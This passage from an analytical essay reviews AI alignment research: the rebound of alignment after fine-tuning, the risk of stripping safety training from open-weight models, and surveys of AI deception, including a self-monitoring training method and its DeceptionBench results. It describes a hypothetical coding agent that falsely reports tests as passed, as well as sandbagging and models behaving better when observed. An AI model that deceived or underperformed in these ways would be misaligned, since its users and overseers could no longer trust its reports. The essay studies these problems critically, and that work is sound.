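*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) may explain part of the drift. It describes models that went through one stage of fine-tuning and then a reverse stage, until their behaviour scored the same as the original model's. Differences remained in how well they predicted the first-stage data, depending on how they had been trained, so they had not fully returned to their original state. Models with a deeper first stage also relearned the first-stage behaviour faster. These findings are compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pre-training can't account for them by itself.

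Another possible explanation is the size of each training step. Training changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability. A model trained on 10,000 safe answers gives an unsafe answer a lower probability than a model trained on 1,000, so training on that unsafe answer changes it more. Fast rebound would then follow from ordinary learning, with no special role for pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) combines this idea with elasticity. It argues that the examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions produce the largest changes and do most to trigger the reversion. An experiment that held the size of the changes fixed while varying the amount of safety training could help separate the two explanations.

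Some aligned behaviours are also harder to change than others. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) examines what happens when a legitimate operator, such as a company that builds a product on a model, gives instructions that conflict with the model's trained behaviour. Some of the models' decisions did not change under these instructions. Light fine-tuning didn't reliably make those decisions easier to change, and in some conditions it made the models more resistant. The paper calls alignment "selectively sticky". This doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, since an instruction in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training on opposite examples. But it does count against the view that alignment is superficial and equally easy to remove everywhere.

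The elasticity paper's best-supported findings are that, in the models tested, fine-tuning was easier to reverse than to extend, and more fine-tuning didn't make the effects last. Its claim that the volume of pre-training data causes this is plausible but much less well supported.

### Open weights and more durable training

The findings matter most for models with published weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can train such a model further, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to fine-tune a model for a customer, or screen the customer's data and test the result. On the project page, Peking University warns that better methods of inverse alignment could compromise even well-aligned open models.

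Rebound adds little to this danger, because a determined attacker needs so little data that needing a quarter less makes little difference. It matters more to developers, who can't assume that a model with ten times as much safety training will be ten times as hard to corrupt, and it may be slightly easier. A safety test run just before release would miss this, because the model with more training would score better.

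*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* proposes choosing later training examples by how strongly they would change the model. This could help a developer who wants to add a skill without damaging safety, but it would not stop someone who wants to damage safety, since that person chooses the examples. A more ambitious response is to put examples of good behaviour into the pre-training data, which makes sense if models do drift back towards whatever they learned from the largest dataset. Mistakes would be expensive to correct, however, because fixing them can mean repeating the largest stage of training.

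## Two surveys: the alignment field and deception by AI

Losing alignment under further training is only one way for an AI system to go wrong. Chen's two surveys cover many others.

### A map of the alignment field

In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) set four aims for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Chen is one of the paper's four joint first authors. A program that orders drugs for a hospital, for example, is robust if it still works as intended in an epidemic unlike anything in its training data, and interpretable if staff can find out why it placed an order. It is controllable if staff can correct it or switch it off, and ethical if it respects moral norms, for instance by not putting richer patients first.

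The survey divides the work towards these aims into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. It includes learning from feedback, as in RLHF, and making sure that good behaviour continues when circumstances change. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but during training it fitted two goals equally well, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

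Backward alignment checks whether a system meets the requirements in practice, and governs its use through laws, company rules and outside audits. Despite the name, it takes place before, during and after training. Developers use its findings to change the requirements for the next round of training, so the two halves form a cycle. A tester who moved the coin would discover the problem, and the developers could then train the program on levels with coins in many places.

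Other researchers have adopted the split between forward and backward alignment, though not always with the same meaning. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defines backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment, which leaves out the testing that is central to Ji and colleagues' definition. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making backward alignment less passive by building safety objectives that institutions can inspect, certify and reuse separately from any one model.

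Chen says in the CV that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the cycle in its research programme on trusted and responsible AI. The CV is the only source for this claim, and "adopted" could mean anything from building a programme around the framework to citing it. Chen also calls the survey a pivotal resource for several international initiatives, including the Bletchley summit on AI safety. The survey came out in late October 2023, so it had little time to influence the summit, which opened on 1 November.

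### What counts as deception

The alignment survey treats deception as one of many possible failures. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) is a survey devoted to it. Chen and Ji led the project, and Chen lists both of them among its six equal first authors.

The team's definition draws on biologists' work on animal signals. A hoverfly is harmless but has a wasp's stripes, so birds leave it alone, and biologists can call this deceptive without asking what the hoverfly intends. In the AI version, a signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

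1. The receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
2. The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, reports that all 42 tests passed when it ran none of them. The user believes the report and releases the code. The first condition holds if approval counts as a benefit, and the team does count continued use and good evaluations. The second holds because releasing the code would be reasonable if it had passed its tests. The third depends on what the agent "believes". Its record of commands contains no test run, and if it answers "no" when the user asks directly whether it ran the tests, it evidently has that information. The report is then deceptive, whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone.

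An ordinary hallucination is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for sources on medieval shipbuilding and it invents a plausible book, which the user cites before thanking the chatbot. The user again acts reasonably, and the thanks could count as a benefit, so whether this is deception depends on the third condition. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the invented book from real ones, its "belief" matches the user's and the invention is just a mistake.

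For such cases, Chen, Fang and colleagues also check whether a false statement is strategic, which they take it to be if the model makes it more often when doing so benefits the model, makes it consistently in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does by making it. Researchers could give the coding agent the same task hundreds of times and tell it in half of the runs that someone will repeat the tests. If false reports are much rarer in those runs, they probably depend on what the agent stands to gain. If the chatbot invents books just as often when the user plans to look them up, the invented books are probably errors.

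These tests are sensible, but they change the definition. The original conditions can be applied to a single message, while the added tests require many, so no single transcript could establish deception under the stricter standard.

### Belief without intention

Chen, Fang and colleagues write that their definition does not attribute intentions to a model or presuppose that it has mental states. But the third condition refers to the signaller's belief. A hoverfly has no beliefs about wasps, so the animal that illustrates the theory would not meet the AI version of the definition.

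The best defence is that belief requires less than intention. A satnav can hold the information that a road is closed without intending anything. *AI Deception* reviews experiments in which researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement was true, sometimes when the model's output was false. If such a method were reliable, researchers could check the third condition without asking about motives. It isn't yet clear how reliable these methods are, because a pattern inside a model can track truth without affecting the model's answers.

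The team could compare the receiver's belief with the facts rather than with the signaller's belief, as the survey's executive summary does when it describes deception over a long interaction. But then an honest mistake that happened to please the user could count as deception. The two versions can also give opposite results. If an agent misreads a log, wrongly concludes that the tests failed and reports that they passed, the user ends up with a true belief that differs from the agent's. The report is deceptive if the user's belief is compared with the agent's, but not if it is compared with the facts.

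The definition avoids intention, but it still needs something like belief to separate deception from error. The team doesn't always avoid intention either, since the survey describes sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, as "deliberate underperformance".

### Incentive, capability and trigger

According to Chen, Fang and colleagues, deception occurs only when three causes are all present. One is an incentive to deceive, which comes from training. A model may imitate lies in its training text or be rewarded for appearing to succeed. It may also come to pursue the appearance of success as a goal in itself. The team compares a student who copies homework to get a good grade with one whose goal is top grades and who therefore cheats in the final exam.

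Capability means being able to notice an opportunity, plan how to use it and carry out the plan. The trigger is something in the situation, such as a gap in supervision, unfamiliar conditions or pressure from a user. In the coding example, developers may have rewarded reports of passing tests without checking that the tests ran, and the agent is capable of writing a convincing report. The trigger comes when the test software won't start and the user wants the work finished by five o'clock.

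This account borrows from research on workplace crime. The "fraud triangle" attributes fraud to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, such as an embezzler's belief that he is only borrowing the money. A later version, the "fraud diamond", adds capability. Peking University credits Chen with drawing on the triangle to propose an "AI Deception Triangle", but the result looks more like the diamond without rationalisation. The omission makes sense because rationalisation is only useful to someone with a conscience.

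Pressure supplies the motive in the fraud triangle, but in the survey it is one of the triggers, and the motive comes from training. This makes the causes harder to separate. If a user threatens to shut a model down for reporting bad news, the threat is part of the situation, but it also seems to give the model an incentive.

The survey uses "emergence" for the process by which these causes produce deception, and "treatment" for the response to it. Treatment includes detecting deception, measuring how prone a model is to it, and reducing it through better rewards, tighter limits on tools or tests under pressure. The two form a cycle because treatment changes the conditions for the next round, and more capable models may deceive in new ways. Ji and colleagues expected each round of their alignment cycle to produce better-aligned systems, whereas Chen, Fang and colleagues describe the deception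 cycle as a cat-and-mouse game, with no guarantee of progress against deception.

### Training a model to check its own reasoning

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had tried one treatment six months earlier. The Chen in that citation is Wenqi Chen, the second author, and Boyuan Chen is sixth of the eleven authors.

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. The team trained models to add a self-check between the reasoning and the answer. For example, a coding agent might write in its chain of thought that the tests won't start, but that it will say they passed because the user wants good news. In the self-check, the agent should flag this plan as deceptive and explain why. It should then admit in its final answer that the tests didn't run.

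The team built training examples by collecting an existing model's reasoning on questions from BeaverTails, the group's safety dataset. GPT-4o wrote the checks, which human annotators then corrected. The team used ordinary fine-tuning to train two small models to produce the reasoning, the check and a safe answer, in that order.

The team also built a test, DeceptionBench, from 180 handwritten scenarios. They cover flattery, breaking rules to reach a goal, avoiding honest answers, hiding abilities, and behaving well only under observation. A neutral question first establishes what the model would say without pressure. The model then faces a scenario with a goal that pulls the other way. GPT-4o counts the response as deceptive if the reasoning still agrees with the neutral answer but the final answer doesn't. The deception rates were:

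| Model | Original, prompted to reason | Fine-tuned without the self-check | Fine-tuned with the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 24.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2% | 26.1% | 15.6% |

The headline result, an average reduction of 43.8%, compares the first and last columns, where the rate fell by 44.9% for Llama and 42.6% for Qwen. The fairest test of the self-check compares the last column with the middle one, whose models trained on the same questions, reasoning and answers. By that comparison, the self-check cut Qwen's rate by 40% and Llama's by only 16%, or about seven scenarios out of 180. Most of Llama's improvement came from the other training data. A version of Llama already trained in step-by-step reasoning scored 22.2% without the self-check, almost as low as the self-checking model.

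The measure is also looser than the definition in the later survey, since it doesn't require that anyone is misled or that the model benefits. A model that reasons its way to one view and then follows an instruction to argue for another could count as deceptive. GPT-4o both wrote the checks for training and scored the test, so the models may partly have learned to match its judgement. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model is aligned well enough to diagnose its own faults.

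In a second experiment, the team used the self-check during reinforcement learning. They rewarded a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for helpful answers, under the constraint that the self-check should find no deception in its reasoning. The group's Safe RLHF constrains harm in the same way. The self-checking model produced less deceptive reasoning than a model trained only on the quality of its answers. Its behaviour also differed less between prompts that described an evaluation and prompts that described real use.

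### Is deception inevitable?

The abstract of the deception survey contains a very strong claim, that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when something triggers them. The argument is that a system trained to maximise some reward will deceive whenever that is the best way to get the reward.

This follows only if "enough" incentive means enough to make deception the best option, and if the system reliably finds and takes the best option. With those assumptions, the claim is nearly true by definition. If a capable model stays honest under pressure, someone can always say that its incentive was too weak or that the pressure wasn't really a trigger. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the three causes separately, predict which models will deceive, and check.

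In the available measurements, models deceive some of the time. All 26 models tested in the self-monitoring paper showed some deception, but even before the new training, Llama and Qwen met the test for deception in only about a third of scenarios designed to provoke it. The survey's conclusion is milder than its abstract, describing deception as "increasingly likely" as systems become more capable and autonomous.

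The word "inevitably" is easier to defend when a system does many tasks. If an agent deceives in 1% of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one deception in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Some deception is therefore almost certain, which matters to anyone running thousands of agents, but this is a much weaker claim than the abstract's.

The evidence for the individual causes is stronger than the evidence that deception is inevitable. The survey cites experiments in which leading models told more falsehoods when prompts pressured them, which supports the role of triggers. In the self-monitoring team's reinforcement learning experiment, the model rewarded only for its answers produced more and more deceptive reasoning as training went on, which fits the idea that incentives to deceive come from training. Neither result shows that a model must deceive when all three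 causes are present.

### Can training remove it without damaging intelligence?

In the caption to the survey's opening figure, Chen, Fang and colleagues write that capability and deception are so closely linked that removing deception is "impossible" without damaging a model's core intelligence. They add that the risk grows exponentially as models become more capable.

To deceive someone, a system has to model what that person believes and plan how to change it, and a good teacher or negotiator needs the same skills. The team cites research in which models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at constructing coherent deceptions. It would be hard to remove the ability to deceive and leave those other skills intact.

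But having an ability is different from being inclined to use it. A locksmith knows how to break into houses, and we don't have to make him worse at his job to keep him honest. The team's evidence is mostly about ability, but the danger comes from inclination. The survey also contains evidence against its own claim. It reports a deception rate of 2.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3, which is generally less capable. The team credits the fall to monitoring of the model's reasoning, although comparing two different models can't show what monitoring alone achieved.

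The self-monitoring results support the same conclusion on a small scale. GPT-4o rated the self-checking models' answers more helpful than the original models' in about 65% of comparisons. The self-check may reduce helpfulness somewhat, since the Llama model fine-tuned without it beat the self-checking one on helpfulness about 60% of the time, but that is far from damaging core intelligence.

Honesty itself also doesn't require a less intelligent model. In the coding example, an agent that admitted the tests wouldn't start would be no less capable than one that pretended to have run them. Such honesty may not last after training, since further fine-tuning can easily undo alignment, but that doesn't mean honesty makes a model less capable.

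The closing pages of *AI Deception* are more careful than the opening. The team warns that artificial tests may overstate how often models deceive, because every detail in the prompt seems to be there for a reason, but may also miss deception that appears only in real use. They compare research on AI scheming with the ape-language projects of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, and ask for control conditions and clearer theory. They also call for AI systems in which honesty is learnable and verifiable, a goal that would make little sense if deception were impossible to remove.

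### The UN brief

Peking University reports that Chen has "shared solutions" with the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The board published a brief, *AI Deception*, on 19 March 2026, thirteen days after the university's profile. Its summary describes deception as misleading people or other systems about what an AI knows, intends or can do. The board expects the risk to grow as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, which is a safer claim than saying deception is inevitable.

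The board and the survey list some of the same causes, including rewards that unintentionally favour deception and deceptive patterns in training data. The board judges that no current detection method is sufficient alone, and recommends international cooperation, shared evaluation standards, and action before more deceptive systems are in wide use.

The UN University page for the brief lists the survey as one of seven further resources. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications*, each brief draws on consultations with board members and contributions from a wide range of scientific experts, whom the page does not name. Chen may have been one of these experts, but the reading list shows only that the board recommended the survey.
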